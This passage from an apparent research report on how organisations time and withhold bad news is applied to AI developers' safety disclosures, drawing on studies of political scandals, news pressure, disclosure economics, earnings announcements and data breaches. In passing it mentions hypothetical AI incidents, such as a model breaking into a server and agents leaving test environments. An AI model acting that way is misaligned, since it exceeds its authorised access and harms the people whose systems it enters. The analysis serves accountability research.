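The second question was whether leaders make a staged retreat, in which they first deny the problem, then admit the problem but deny responsibility, and admit both only when they can sustain neither denial. Hood and colleagues tested this with event history analysis, which measures how long it takes for something to happen. For each type of response, they measured the time from the start of the scandal to the first response, and then from each response to the next of the same type. After 31 days, about 25% of the waiting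 periods for a denial of the problem had not yet ended, against roughly 40% for a denial of responsibility and 50% for an admission of responsibility, which is the order expected in a staged retreat. The order no longer held after about 40 days, and leaders had made their admissions of responsibility well before they had finished denying it.

A statistical model of the same data also partly confirmed this. The expected time before leaders admitted responsibility was 85% shorter for those who had already denied it, though the confidence interval runs from 16% to 97%. Having earlier denied that there was a problem made no significant difference.

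The counts for each leader weaken the result further. Of the 21 denials of responsibility, 20 came from the Chrétien scandal, and 15 of the 22 admissions came from Clinton's. Ahern and Blair never used this middle stage. None of the four leaders went through all three stages in order, and the pattern comes largely from pooling four rather different cases. It is fair to expect denial first and contrition later, but the study gives little reason to expect the stage in between.

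To test whether these responses reduced blame, Hood and colleagues used a time-series model covering 1,748 days. It estimated how a response changed the blame score on the next two days, again controlling for the previous day's score. They ran the model once with all responses and once with only personal ones, meaning public statements by the leader or quotations directly attributed to the leader.

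| Response | All: next day | All: second day | Personal: next day | Personal: second day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the problem | +1.2* | +0.4 | +0.2 | −2.7* |
| Admits the problem, denies responsibility | +0.3 | +3.1* | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Admits problem and responsibility | −0.3 | 0.0 | −6.1* | −3.9* |

An asterisk marks an estimate that is statistically significant at the 5% level. Taken together, the responses had no useful effect, and denials tended to make the coverage worse. When a leader personally accepted responsibility, however, the score tended to be about six points lower the next day. This is a large effect, but it rests on few cases, and leaders choose when to accept responsibility. Some may have done so just as the newspapers were about to run out of material anyway.

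Companies should be careful about copying these personal apologies. Each scandal concerned the conduct or judgement of one famous person, who could plausibly apologise for it. An unsigned post on a developer's website is more like a spokesperson's statement, which did no good in these scandals, than a president's confession on national television. A statement signed by a chief executive would be closer to that confession.

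A lower blame score also doesn't necessarily mean more public support, so measuring a response's effect on the public requires surveying people. Clinton's approval rating peaked during the impeachment proceedings, while newspapers were still covering the affair heavily.

### Taking the blame, and telling first

Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, ran survey experiments in which people read about a crisis and about an elected executive who either accepted responsibility or shifted it to others. Some cases were stylised and others came from real events. Accepting blame preserved more of the executive's public support than deflecting it did, apparently because it gave people a better opinion of the executive's leadership.

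This agrees with the newspaper study, and the finding is somewhat more credible because the methods are so different. Both favour accepting responsibility, although the newspaper study compares it with denial and the survey experiments compare it with shifting blame. Still, Miller and Reeves found that executives do best if there is no crisis at all, which is what a developer hopes for when it keeps an incident quiet. Companies also face lawsuits, in which an admission can become evidence against them. An apology is risky even for politicians. Hansson notes that superiors may take it as a confession and dismiss the person who made it, or that critics may respond with further demands.

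Neither study varied who revealed the bad news. Psychologists have done this in research on "stealing thunder", which means disclosing something damaging about yourself before an opponent can. In 1993 Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle staged one criminal and one civil mock trial. Some jurors heard the damaging evidence from the opposing side, others heard it first from the side it damaged, and a third group didn't hear it. The evidence did less damage when the side it hurt raised it first.

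Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen applied the idea to organisations in a 2005 experiment. Participants found a company in a crisis more credible if it had broken the news itself, and the more credible they found it, the less severe they thought the crisis was. But in further mock trials in 2003, Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams found that the tactic's advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the other side had used it on them. A developer that discloses a failure early and is then accused of doing so for show may gain little.

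The benefit in these experiments comes from speaking before the opponent does, and they don't measure the effect of speaking before a launch. A developer that discloses an incident five days after its launch still steals thunder if no journalist or researcher knew about it, so it can have a quiet launch and still get some credit for honesty. The research on stealing thunder therefore gives a company no reason to disclose sooner if it is confident of keeping the secret that long.

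### A developer that waits and is exposed

If an outsider publishes first, the developer loses the benefit of telling its own story and has to move from anticipatory blame avoidance (the fox's position) to reactive blame avoidance (the lion's), with fewer options. Agency and policy strategies are mostly useless by this point. According to Hinterleitner and Sager, organisations usually can't set them up at short notice, and the strategies lack credibility when they try. A safety framework published three days after a scandal will calm few people at the time, though it may improve the company's later conduct.

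If the developer behaves like the politicians, it will first deny that there was much of a problem, and press coverage will then get worse or stay the same. The evidence suggests it would do better if a senior executive promptly accepted responsibility in person.

The developer also has more blame to accept once people find out that it stayed silent for eight weeks. While the story is only that a model broke into a server, people can blame the model, and the developer can say that nobody expected such behaviour. But managers chose the silence and could have avoided it, so it meets both parts of the definition of blame more clearly than the original incident did. The complaint that Killoran and Park call condemnation then has a human target. The developer may have an honest explanation, such as a third party's request for time to repair its software, but it would have to prove this to people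 who have just learned that it kept something from them.

No study has measured how much more damage exposure does than voluntary disclosure in such a case, but a rough calculation shows when waiting loses fewer customers. In the earlier launch example, disclosing a failure a week beforehand deters ten new customers, and disclosing it a week afterwards loses three. If exposure by an outsider loses 24, and *x* is the probability of exposure before the planned disclosure date, waiting loses 24*x* + 3(1 − *x*) customers on average. This is fewer than ten only if *x* is below one-third.

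The best time to disclose depends heavily on how many outsiders know of the incident. If each has an independent 5% chance of revealing it before the planned date, the risk of exposure is 30% with seven outsiders and 34% with eight. The developer should wait if seven know, but publish now if eight do, even if the launch is tomorrow. Different assumptions would move this threshold, but a developer that manages blame competently should time its disclosures around launches mainly when few outsiders know of the failure, and disclose early when many do. Thousands of posts on a public wiki, even a dormant one, are hard to keep secret, so OpenAI's silence about them until researchers published looks more like a failure to see the problem than skilful blame avoidance.

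## How governments time bad news to public attention

A developer that holds back a disclosure until after a launch hopes that fewer people will care by then. How many people care depends partly on what else is in the news. Researchers have studied this kind of timing in governments for decades, and the best studies use daily records of television news to test whether officials choose when to act based on competing stories.

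### Limited attention

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a problem follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first, or pre-problem, stage, the problem may already be serious, but only specialists care. In the second, an event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. In the third, they realise how much a solution would cost. In the fourth, they gradually lose interest. In the last, the problem gets only occasional attention, although programmes that began in the second stage often continue.

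If Downs was right, a failure that becomes public in the second stage does more damage than the same failure in the fourth, and may also bring new rules. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea on American domestic issues and found that government organisations were most active when public concern peaked or immediately afterwards. But the cycle can last for years, and people in it can't easily tell which stage they have reached. The cycle might explain why a company keeps quiet during a public panic, but not which day of the week it chooses to publish.

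The choice of day depends more on competing news. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg devised a measure called news pressure, which later studies of timing adopted. It is the median, across American television networks, of the total minutes each evening news programme gave to its top three stories. On October 3, 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three stories took up 16 and a half minutes of the half-hour programmes, the highest figure of that year.

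They then looked at 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002, about 10% of which reached the American evening news. When news pressure over the 40 days after a disaster was 2.4 minutes higher, the disaster was four percentage points less likely to be covered and three points less likely to receive US government relief. During the Olympic Games, coverage was five points less likely and relief six points less likely. In one case from May 1999, a storm killed 278 people in India on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks ignored the storm and the US government sent no relief, though a similar Indian storm a year earlier had received both. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, a disaster at the time of highest news pressure must cause six times as many casualties as one at the lowest to have the same chance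 of relief.

This study shows that choosing a date would work, but not that anyone does so, because nobody chooses when an earthquake happens. The networks were also about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Unrelated news reduces a story's coverage, but similar news seems to increase it. A developer that wanted little coverage of its own rogue agent would therefore be unwise to disclose the incident just after news of another company's.

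### Dumping and diversion

Officials can exploit limited attention in two ways, both presentational strategies in Hood's terms. In news dumping, they time the release of bad news to coincide with a bigger story. For example, a minister might hold a damning report until the Friday of a royal wedding. In diversion, they bring forward other news to distract from the bad news. If a newspaper published the report on Monday, the minister might respond on Tuesday by announcing a tax cut that the government had planned for the following month.

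A minister can reschedule either bad news or a distracting story so that the two come out close together. To tell which was moved, an outsider has to know which date the minister could change and what the original plan was. If the minister controls both dates, as an AI developer does when it schedules its own disclosure and launch, the dates alone don't show which one was moved.

Deliberate timing is hard to tell from coincidence. One good test compares events that officials can foresee with events that they can't. A government can plan an unpopular measure for the day of an election or a World Cup match, but not for the day of an earthquake. If its bad news clusters around both kinds of event, something other than planning is probably responsible, such as the way researchers measured the news.

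### Military operations on the eve of big events

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, applied this test to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They compared the dates of deadly attacks by each side between September 2000 and November 2011 with news pressure on American television, measured without stories about Israel or Palestine. They hypothesized that the Israeli government wanted to limit American coverage of operations that might kill civilians. They had no clear expectation for Palestinian groups, because publicity could reduce sympathy for these groups in the United States but help them recruit elsewhere.

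"Attack When the World Is Not Watching?" compares ordinary days with days of scheduled events that took up a lot of news time, including US general elections, presidential inaugurations and the football World Cup. Israeli forces carried out deadly attacks on 38.7% of ordinary days and on about 53% of the 159 days with such events. After controls for season, year and recent Palestinian attacks, the difference was 11 percentage points. Palestinian attacks were about equally common on both kinds of day. American disasters with many deaths also filled the news, but Israeli attacks did not become more frequent around them.

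Two further comparisons support the idea that the timing was deliberate. The army carries out targeted killings, or attacks on particular militants, whenever it gets the chance, so it can't easily postpone them. When news pressure on the next day was four minutes higher, the probability of a targeted killing rose by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for other deadly attacks. News pressure also predicted attacks with heavy weapons such as missiles, which are more likely to kill civilians, but not attacks with light weapons. This second difference is less certain because it is significant only at the 10% level.

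Israeli attacks tended to come the day before heavy news. American networks were more likely to report an attack on the day it happened than on the next day, so a government that only wanted to avoid coverage should have attacked on the day of the heavy news. But Durante and Zhuravskaya had analysts code 755 news reports on the conflict and found that next-day reports more often included funerals, personal stories of civilian victims and interviews with their families. Attacking the day before heavy news would therefore have reduced the coverage that does the most harm to a government's image.

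The study can't show whether the army moved operations to busier days or cancelled some that would have fallen on quiet ones. The three World Cups in the period, each about a month long, probably account for roughly half of the 159 days, so a flare-up that happened to coincide with one of them would weigh heavily in the result. Elections are also a problematic measure of competing news because they affect politics directly, which is why Eisensee and Strömberg refused to use them. An American election distracts diplomats as well as journalists, and the Israeli government might have expected a milder official response during one, regardless of the television coverage.

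A public statement by Moshe Ya'alon also suggests intent. In 2002, shortly before he became the Israeli army's chief of staff, he said the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them harder to photograph. This makes it much more plausible that someone consulted the World Cup fixtures, though it doesn't prove it.

### Executive orders under a hostile Congress

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the government. It needs no vote in Congress, and the president alone decides when to sign it, so it is a closer match for a voluntary safety disclosure than a military operation is. *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019) studies the 1,647 orders that presidents signed between 1979 and 2016.

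When the opposing party controlled at least one chamber of Congress, presidents were more likely to sign orders on the eve of days with heavy news. When the next day's news pressure was five minutes higher, the probability of an order rose by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 10%. There was no effect when the president's own party controlled Congress. This fits a motive of avoiding blame, because a hostile Congress has more reason to attack a president for bypassing it. Under divided government, news about executive orders was associated with a 0.7-point rise in disapproval of the president, but there was no rise otherwise.

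The effect came from orders on subjects where the president and Congress had recently disagreed. The timing of orders that responded to emergencies was not related to the news, and neither was the timing of orders that television had already discussed in the week before the signing, which could no longer be hidden. To separate foreseeable from unforeseeable news, Djourelova and Durante used a dictionary that links words to emotions. Reports full of words like "inauguration" counted as anticipated, and those full of words like "earthquake" as surprising. Only anticipated news predicted more signings the day before. Mass shootings, major earthquakes and terrorist attacks raised news pressure but were not significantly related to when orders were signed.

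Here too, next-day reports were more critical of the president than same-day reports. They more often included reactions from Congress, while same-day reports more often showed the signing ceremony or official statements.

The study's main weakness is that it can't separate dumping from diversion. About 15% of the anticipated news mentioned the president, and orders tended to precede both this news and news that the White House presumably didn't control. A president who signs an unpopular order on Monday and gives a big speech on Tuesday may have moved the order, the speech or neither. It is also unclear how much presidents had to gain, since only about 1.4% of orders reached the evening news within a day. But contentious orders, which drive the result, got considerably more coverage.

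Even a real pattern of timing is weak evidence that any single action was timed. Suppose that deliberate timing accounts for all of the excess. On 1,000 days followed by an extra five minutes of news pressure, presidents would sign orders on about 123, compared with 100 otherwise, so 23 of the 123, or 19%, would have been timed to the news. For Israeli attacks on days with big events, the same calculation with the unadjusted figures gives 27%. Someone who assumed that every such order or attack was deliberately timed would be wrong in about three-quarters of cases or more.

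### Tweets as diversion

The best-known statistical study of diversion is *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion* (Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, 2020). It covers the first two years of Donald Trump's first term, when the special prosecutor Robert Mueller was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. The study counted reports on the investigation in *The New York Times* and on ABC's evening news, and how often Trump tweeted the words "China", "jobs" and "immigration", three of his favourite subjects.

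Each additional ABC headline about Russia or Mueller was associated with about 0.2 more mentions of these words on the same day. Each additional mention was followed by almost 0.5 fewer occurrences of "Russia" or "Mueller" in the next day's *New York Times*. The first link is fairly solid, but the second was only borderline significant in the basic model for each outlet, and weaker still in one version of a model that estimated both links together.

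Lewandowsky and colleagues also checked subjects that posed no threat to Trump. Brexit coverage had no significant effect on his tweets, but this comparison is weak evidence because the estimated effect was larger than that of Mueller coverage in the same newspaper (0.028 against 0.012). The Brexit estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and a formal test found no significant difference between the two effects. A wider search through Trump's vocabulary was more convincing. For five harmless topics, including skiing and gardening, only two of 7,425 word pairs showed both diversion and a later fall in coverage. The share was 40 times higher for the Mueller investigation.

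No study of this kind can exclude a hidden cause, such as a political event that prompts both the coverage and the tweets. Lewandowsky and colleagues call this the biggest threat to their conclusions. They also don't claim to know whether Trump was diverting attention on purpose. He could have produced much the same data by getting angry at the morning's headlines and tweeting about many subjects.

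### "A very good day"

Direct evidence that governments deliberately time bad news is rare, and the most famous example comes from Britain. On September 11, 2001, Jo Moore was an adviser to Stephen Byers, the minister for transport and local government. Clement (2001), in *Infamous memo on expenses baffles specialists*, reported that Moore emailed senior colleagues within an hour of the second plane hitting the World Trade Center. She wrote that it was now "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury" and suggested councillors' expenses.

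The department made announcements on councillors' allowances and pensions the next day. This may not have been news dumping, because Byers told Parliament that the date was "as planned from the week before", according to Hansard (2001), the official record of its proceedings. If so, the email shows that an adviser wanted to bury the news, but not that anyone changed the date. The internal correspondence might have settled the question, but when the opposition politician Theresa May asked for it, Byers cited the government's rules on what it did not disclose (Hansard, 2001).

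In a later debate, also in Hansard, May listed other bad news from the following weeks, including worse mathematics results among 11-year-olds and the cancellation of an athletics stadium. Andrew Miller, a member of the governing party, asked whether the opposition would have kept quiet if ministers had held all this back for a month. May didn't answer directly. The question was fair, because a government seems to be burying bad news if it publishes during a crisis and withholding it if it waits. An AI developer that finishes an incident report the day before a launch has the same problem.

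The email also shows a limit of the test based on foreseeable events. Nobody in the department could have foreseen the attacks, but an adviser with an announcement ready could react to them within the hour. The two large studies found no sign that governments used surprises this way, perhaps because military operations and executive orders take longer to arrange. A finished blog post can be published immediately, so a developer could use a surprise almost as easily as a planned event.

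Moore's suggestion backfired on the government. It led to a parliamentary debate, an official warning for Moore and a public apology, and it made councillors' expenses far better known than they would have been on an ordinary day.

### Fridays and holidays

Officials can also release bad news when fewer people are reading. David Gergen, who worked on communications for Ronald Reagan, advised anyone with unwelcome news to "put it out Friday afternoon at 4pm" (Djourelova and Durante). *Blame Games* (Resodihardjo, 2023) lists holidays and rituals among the factors that research has found to affect how a dispute over blame develops.

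A holiday could slow a dispute over bad news, since parliaments don't sit, critics are hard to reach, and the story is a week old by the time everyone is back. But there is also less competing news, so editors may give a scandal more coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg found that news pressure was exceptionally low in May and June, so early summer would be a bad time to release bad news even if many readers were away. Bad news can also pile up before a holiday simply because people try to finish their work before they leave. Anyone who counts disclosures before Christmas should therefore check whether the company also published more good or neutral news that week.

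### Two predictions for an AI developer

If AI developers release bad news when public attention is elsewhere, their safety disclosures should coincide with or closely follow big launches, either their own or a rival's. The pattern around rivals' launches is more revealing, because routine and the time it takes to investigate can also put disclosures just after a developer's own launch, but they don't tie disclosures to another company's schedule.

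In the government studies, officials acted the day before heavy news because coverage was most critical on the second day. Coverage of a safety disclosure may well follow the same pattern, with the company's own account on the first day and outside experts' objections on the second. A developer using the same tactic would then disclose the day before a rival's launch, if it knew the date. It would be less keen to disclose the day before its own launch, because the first reviews of the new model could mention the failure. A researcher who counts only disclosures on or after launch day would miss those timed just before a rival's launch, so the count for rivals' launches should include the day before.

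If developers use launches as a diversion, they will bring the next launch forward after bad news breaks. Trump could write a diversionary tweet in a minute, but a developer has to train and test a model, write its system card, reserve computing capacity and prepare its business customers. It can't do all that in the few days that a scandal dominates the news. At most, it can bring forward a launch that is almost ready.

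Suppose a developer launches a model every 60 days and can bring each launch forward by up to five days. If bad news breaks on a random day, the chance that a launch is close enough to move is 5 in 60, or about 8%. With a launch every 30 days, the chance is about 17%. When the developer controls the date of the bad news, dumping is far more practical than moving a launch, because holding back a finished post until the next launch takes a single email.

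Diversion makes more sense when an outsider has published the bad news, because the developer can no longer choose when it comes out. Even then, the developer could bring forward a price cut or a new feature more easily than a new model. Researchers could count these smaller announcements as well, but a company that announces something every other day would then seem to be diverting attention from every scandal it has. Researchers would need evidence that the company had changed the date, such as an earlier schedule given to customers or journalists. If the company had already told its customers to expect the launch on that day, it didn't move the launch to cover the scandal.

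## How companies withhold, delay and cluster bad news

A company can often keep bad news secret, unlike a president, who can choose when to sign an executive order but can't hide it for long. The company therefore first has to decide whether to disclose the news at all. Economists have modelled this decision since about 1980. Their models may also explain why different companies often disclose bad news within a few weeks of each other.

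### Why silence should fail

In the simplest model, no company manages to hide anything. Suppose every company knows its own value, values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a company can prove its value to investors or stay silent but can't lie. Investors price each silent company at the average value of all the silent ones.

If only firms worth 90 or more disclose, the silent firms are worth 45 on average. A firm worth 80 then loses 35 by staying silent, so it discloses, and so does every other firm worth more than 45. The remaining silent firms are worth 22.5 on average, which gives those worth more than 22.5 a reason to disclose, and so on until only worthless firms have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that it can't stop halfway. If investors priced silent firms at 20, only firms worth 20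 or less would stay silent. Those firms are worth less than 20 on average, so investors would be paying too much.

If AI developers were in this position, customers would assume that a developer silent about safety was hiding the worst possible failure, so any developer with something better to report would disclose it.

### Dye's explanation for silence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as a profit forecast, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Dye argued that managers can withhold bad news because investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has no news.

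To see how much a firm can hide this way, let *q* be the probability that a firm knows its own value, and let *T* be the value below which informed firms stay silent. Uninformed firms are always silent. They make up a share 1 − *q* of all firms and are worth 50 on average. Informed firms worth less than *T* make up a share *q* × *T*/100 and are worth *T*/2 on average. Investors therefore price a silent firm at

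[(1 − *q*) × 50 + *q* × (*T*/100) × (*T*/2)] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *T*/100].

This price must equal *T*. If it were higher, firms worth slightly more than *T* would also keep quiet, and if it were lower, firms worth slightly less would disclose. Setting the two equal and simplifying gives

(1 − *q*)(50 − *T*) = *qT*²/200.

With *q* = 0.5, this becomes *T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is *T* = −100 + √20,000, or about 41.4. With *q* = 0.9, it becomes 9*T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, so *T* = (−200 + √400,000)/18, or about 24.0. The general solution is *T* = 100√(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

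| Probability that a firm is informed | Informed firms stay silent below | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 90% |

Investors price the silent firms correctly as a group, but they can't tell them apart. When half of all firms are informed, a firm that knows it is worth 5 sells for 41 if it keeps quiet. An uninformed firm worth 50 on average also sells for 41, so firms with nothing to report are undervalued because others are hiding bad news.

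### From share values to safety incidents

For an AI developer, *q* is roughly the probability that it would notice a failure. A developer gains less from silence when outsiders think it monitors its models well. If it has promised to review its agents' logs every week, for example, outsiders are less likely to assume it is silent because it knows nothing. A developer that wants to withhold news of failures therefore has a reason to be vague about its monitoring, though it may also be vague to avoid telling attackers what it watches.

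Dye's model probably understates how easily a developer can hide an incident. Unravelling starts with the best firms, which can prove that they are worth 90 or 100. But a developer without incidents can hardly prove that none of its agents ever left a test environment, so its silence looks just like that of a developer with a serious breach, even if outsiders know that both monitor everything. Regular reports by an outside auditor would come closest to proof.

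Firms can also stay silent when everybody knows that they are informed, if disclosure is costly. Smith traces this idea to papers by Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983. Suppose disclosure costs a firm 10 and firms worth less than *T* stay silent. Silent firms are then worth *T*/2 on average. A firm worth exactly *T* is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when *T* − 10 = *T*/2, so the threshold is 20. For an AI developer, disclosure could be costly because describing a failure reveals a weakness to attackers or a model's workings to rivals, in which case its silence would have little to do with blame.

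Neither model explains why managers reveal as much bad news as they do. Smith points out that both assume managers care only about the current share price, but managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Reputation also matters to an AI developer that plans more launches, because it needs people to believe its future system cards.

### How bad public news sets off a cluster

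Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer extended Dye's model in 2011 by letting firms choose when to disclose. They wanted to explain disclosure clustering, in which several organisations disclose similar bad news at around the same time. According to their paper, *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, companies in the same industry tend to issue earnings warnings together, but good news doesn't cluster in this way. Companies also tend to issue these warnings sooner when the market is doing badly.

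The worked example shows why. With *q* = 0.5, informed firms worth less than 41.4 stay silent. Suppose bad news about the whole industry then convinces investors that values range only from 0 to 60. The threshold falls in proportion, to about 25. A firm worth 30 stayed silent when investors valued silent firms at about 41, but it now discloses because they would value it at only about 25 if it didn't. Every informed firm worth between 25 and 41 does the same, although none of them has learned anything new about itself.

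Good public news has no such effect. If investors come to believe that values range from 40 to 100, the price of a silent firm rises to about 69, and no silent firm wants to disclose. A firm that had already disclosed a value of 50 would regret it. Firms can't take back a disclosure, so they have a reason to wait when they expect public news soon. The numbers above ignore this waiting. Acharya describes a possible "information blackout" before such news, in which firms disclose nothing voluntarily.

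For AI developers, the bad public news could be a rival's incident. In experiments by Manoli and colleagues, one AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of AIs in general. If customers similarly assume that every developer has had a serious incident, developers that have had only mild ones gain by publishing them. The theory therefore predicts that developers will disclose incidents soon after a rival's bad news, regardless of their own launch schedules, and that these incidents will be less serious than people had assumed.

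Voluntary disclosure is also weaker evidence of candour when it follows a rival's bad news. A developer that discloses three mild incidents the week after a rival discloses a serious one may have kept them quiet for months and disclosed them only when staying silent became riskier.

### Earnings announcements on Fridays and after hours

The largest body of evidence on when companies release bad news comes from quarterly profit reports. Listed US companies have to publish these reports but choose the day and hour, and researchers can measure how bad the news was by comparing each report with analysts' forecasts.

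DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, studied 143,583 announcements made between January 1995 and June 2006, of which 8,166 came on a Friday. Share prices initially reacted 15% less to Friday announcements, but the delayed reaction over the following weeks was 70% larger. About 60% of the total reaction to Friday announcements was delayed, compared with 40% for announcements on other days. They attributed this to investors being distracted by the coming weekend.

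In their model, a manager who cares about the current share price saves sufficiently bad news for a day when many investors are distracted. A manager who cares only about the long-term price has no preference about the day, because the price eventually ends up the same. Companies did report worse news on Fridays, which fits managers trying to protect the short-term price. An AI developer preparing to raise money or sign a large customer might have the same motive, since a few weeks without much attention to the bad news could be enough to close the deal.

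deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, measured attention more directly, by counting news articles, downloads of company filings and Google searches and by timing how quickly analysts updated their forecasts. They used 120,165 announcements from 2000 to 2011.

| When companies announced | News articles | Downloads of filings | Earnings relative to forecasts |
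|---|---|---|---|
| After trading hours | 7% fewer | 19% fewer | 70% lower |
| Busiest reporting days | 12% fewer | 30% fewer | 100% lower |
| Fridays | No clear difference | No clear difference | 190% lower |

Companies released their worst news on Fridays, although people paid about as much attention then as on other days. deHaan and colleagues concluded that managers either wrongly believe people pay less attention on Fridays or choose Fridays for some other reason. If managers hold that mistaken belief, choosing Fridays is still an attempt to avoid blame, even though it doesn't work.

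Choosing a Friday may backfire. Share prices fell when companies merely scheduled an announcement for a Friday, perhaps because investors expected bad news. But investors don't always infer bad news from scheduling. *Time Will Tell* found that companies that scheduled their announcements later than expected reported worse news, and that share prices didn't reflect this until the announcement.

A Friday release may be better at burying news meant for the public. Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) quotes a study of health regulators' alerts about drug side effects. People shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media, and between 23% and 66% fewer news articles mentioned them. Doctors and patients have less reason to look out for an alert than analysts have to read a Friday afternoon earnings report, which is part of their job. AI safety disclosures have both public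 and specialist readers, so the public might miss a Friday post while specialists still notice it.

### What the earnings studies show about motive

Managers usually know how bad the news is when they choose the date. According to deHaan and colleagues, the average company has draft accounts within five days of the end of a quarter, but the median company does not set its announcement date until about two weeks after the quarter ends. Managers therefore have the opportunity to hide bad news, but this timing alone does not show that they do so.

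In a 1994 survey cited by deHaan and colleagues, more than a third of respondents said they would change the disclosure date depending on the news. In a 2005 survey, 53% of executives said they favoured neither good nor bad news when deciding how fast to disclose. Managers have little reason to admit to hiding bad news, so the true share who would do it is probably higher than these surveys suggest.

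In any given year, 81.6% of companies moved at least one quarterly announcement to a different weekday. DeHaan and colleagues suppose that most of these moves had innocent causes, such as executives' schedules. Because date changes are so common, people are unlikely to notice one made to hide bad news. An AI developer with a fixed schedule for incident reports would find it harder to disguise such a change than a developer that publishes whenever it likes.

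Evidence on evening announcements is mixed. *Corporate Governance and the Timing of Earnings Announcements* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2011) found no higher proportion of bad news outside trading hours. The researchers suggested that companies announce then to give all investors time to absorb the report before trading resumes. This doesn't necessarily contradict deHaan and colleagues, since a few very bad reports could make the news worse on average without much changing the proportion that is bad.

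*Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016) later found a much narrower pattern. It considered weekday and time of day together and concluded that only announcements on Friday evenings looked like rational opportunism. These contained the worst news, and company insiders then traded in the direction of the news. Such trades are better evidence of motive than the announcement date, because they suggest that insiders expected the share price to keep moving. This kind of evidence isn't available for AI developers whose shares don't trade publicly.

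### The selection critique

The same three researchers also challenged the evidence that investors are less attentive on Fridays. Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, explains that the problem is selection, because companies that announce on Fridays may differ from companies that never do.

Suppose one group of companies never makes announcements on Fridays, and their share prices move by 4% when they make one. A second group makes announcements on any day of the week, and their share prices move by 2% whichever day they choose. The average reaction is then 2% on Fridays and between 2% and 4% on other days. Friday seems to weaken the reaction, even though no company would get a different reaction by changing the day.

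To test whether Friday itself caused the weaker reaction, Michaely and colleagues compared Monday-to-Thursday announcements by companies that had announced on a Friday at least once with those by companies that never had. If Friday were the cause, reactions to the two groups should have been similar on those days. But the companies that sometimes used Fridays got a weaker reaction from Monday to Thursday too, for all five kinds of announcement studied, which included earnings, mergers and dividend changes. Among these companies, reactions on Fridays were no different from those on other days.

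The critique undermines the claim that choosing a Friday weakens the market's reaction, but not the finding that companies release worse news on Fridays. It also applies to AI. If developers that disclose soon after launches attract less criticism than others, this may be because they are smaller or have milder incidents, rather than because of their timing. Comparing the same developer's disclosures soon after launches and at other times removes stable differences between developers, but not differences between incidents.

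### Delayed bad news

Studies of the weekday or hour when companies release news can detect only short delays. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009), S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki looked for longer ones. They reasoned that if managers let good news leak out but store up bad news, investors will know most of the good news before it is announced, but the bad news will surprise them. Share prices should then fall more after bad announcements than they rise after good ones. They found this pattern for changes in dividends and for managers' own profit forecasts, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news.

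Their method is clever because it doesn't require knowing when managers learned the news, which outsiders rarely know. But negativity bias among investors would produce the same pattern without any delay. Managers may also have had good reasons for a delay, such as checking the figures. And deHaan and colleagues list several studies in which managers seemed to release bad news early, to reduce the risk of lawsuits or avoid a reputation for withholding it.

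### Data breaches on busy news days

A data breach is probably the closest corporate parallel to an AI incident, because it happens inside a company's systems, outsiders may not know about it, and the company investigates before telling the public. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, studied breaches that companies announced in the United States between 2008 and 2018. They adapted the measure of news pressure used in the studies of governments, basing it on *The Wall Street Journal* instead of television.

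They also used only the predictable part of news pressure, which companies can plan around. When predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher, companies announced 4.44% more breaches. Even if companies deliberately timed all these extra announcements, that would account for only about one in 24 of the breaches announced on such days.

Companies were more likely to time their disclosure of a breach when it was severe or had causes inside the company. Severe breaches do more harm, and a company can't easily blame outside hackers for its own mistakes. Companies thus seem to have timed disclosure of the breaches for which they could expect the most blame, as Hinterleitner and Sager's account of anticipatory blame avoidance would predict.

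Investigation time doesn't explain this pattern well. Severe breaches may take longer to investigate, but a longer investigation shouldn't be more likely to end on a busy day. The business calendar is a more serious alternative explanation. If companies' lawyers and directors approve announcements mainly at times of the year when business news is also heavy, breach announcements will fall on busy days without anyone trying to hide them.

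Foerderer and Schuetz estimated that a breach announced on a day of average news pressure reduced a company's market value by a median of $347 million, compared with $85 million when news pressure was one standard deviation higher. The selection critique applies here too, since companies that announce on busy news days may differ from the rest. But if their breaches tend to be more severe, as the study suggests, their share prices should fall further, so this difference alone would cause the estimate to understate the benefit of a busy day.

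An excess of 4.44% is surprisingly small with $262 million at stake. Many companies may have been unable to wait because of legal deadlines, or because journalists or customers already knew. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, Foerderer argued that longer deadlines give companies more room to plan. If so, OpenAI's target of six business days for simple cases leaves it little time to wait for a busy day. It has more time with complex cases, which it handles more slowly and which are likely to include the incidents that attract the most blame.

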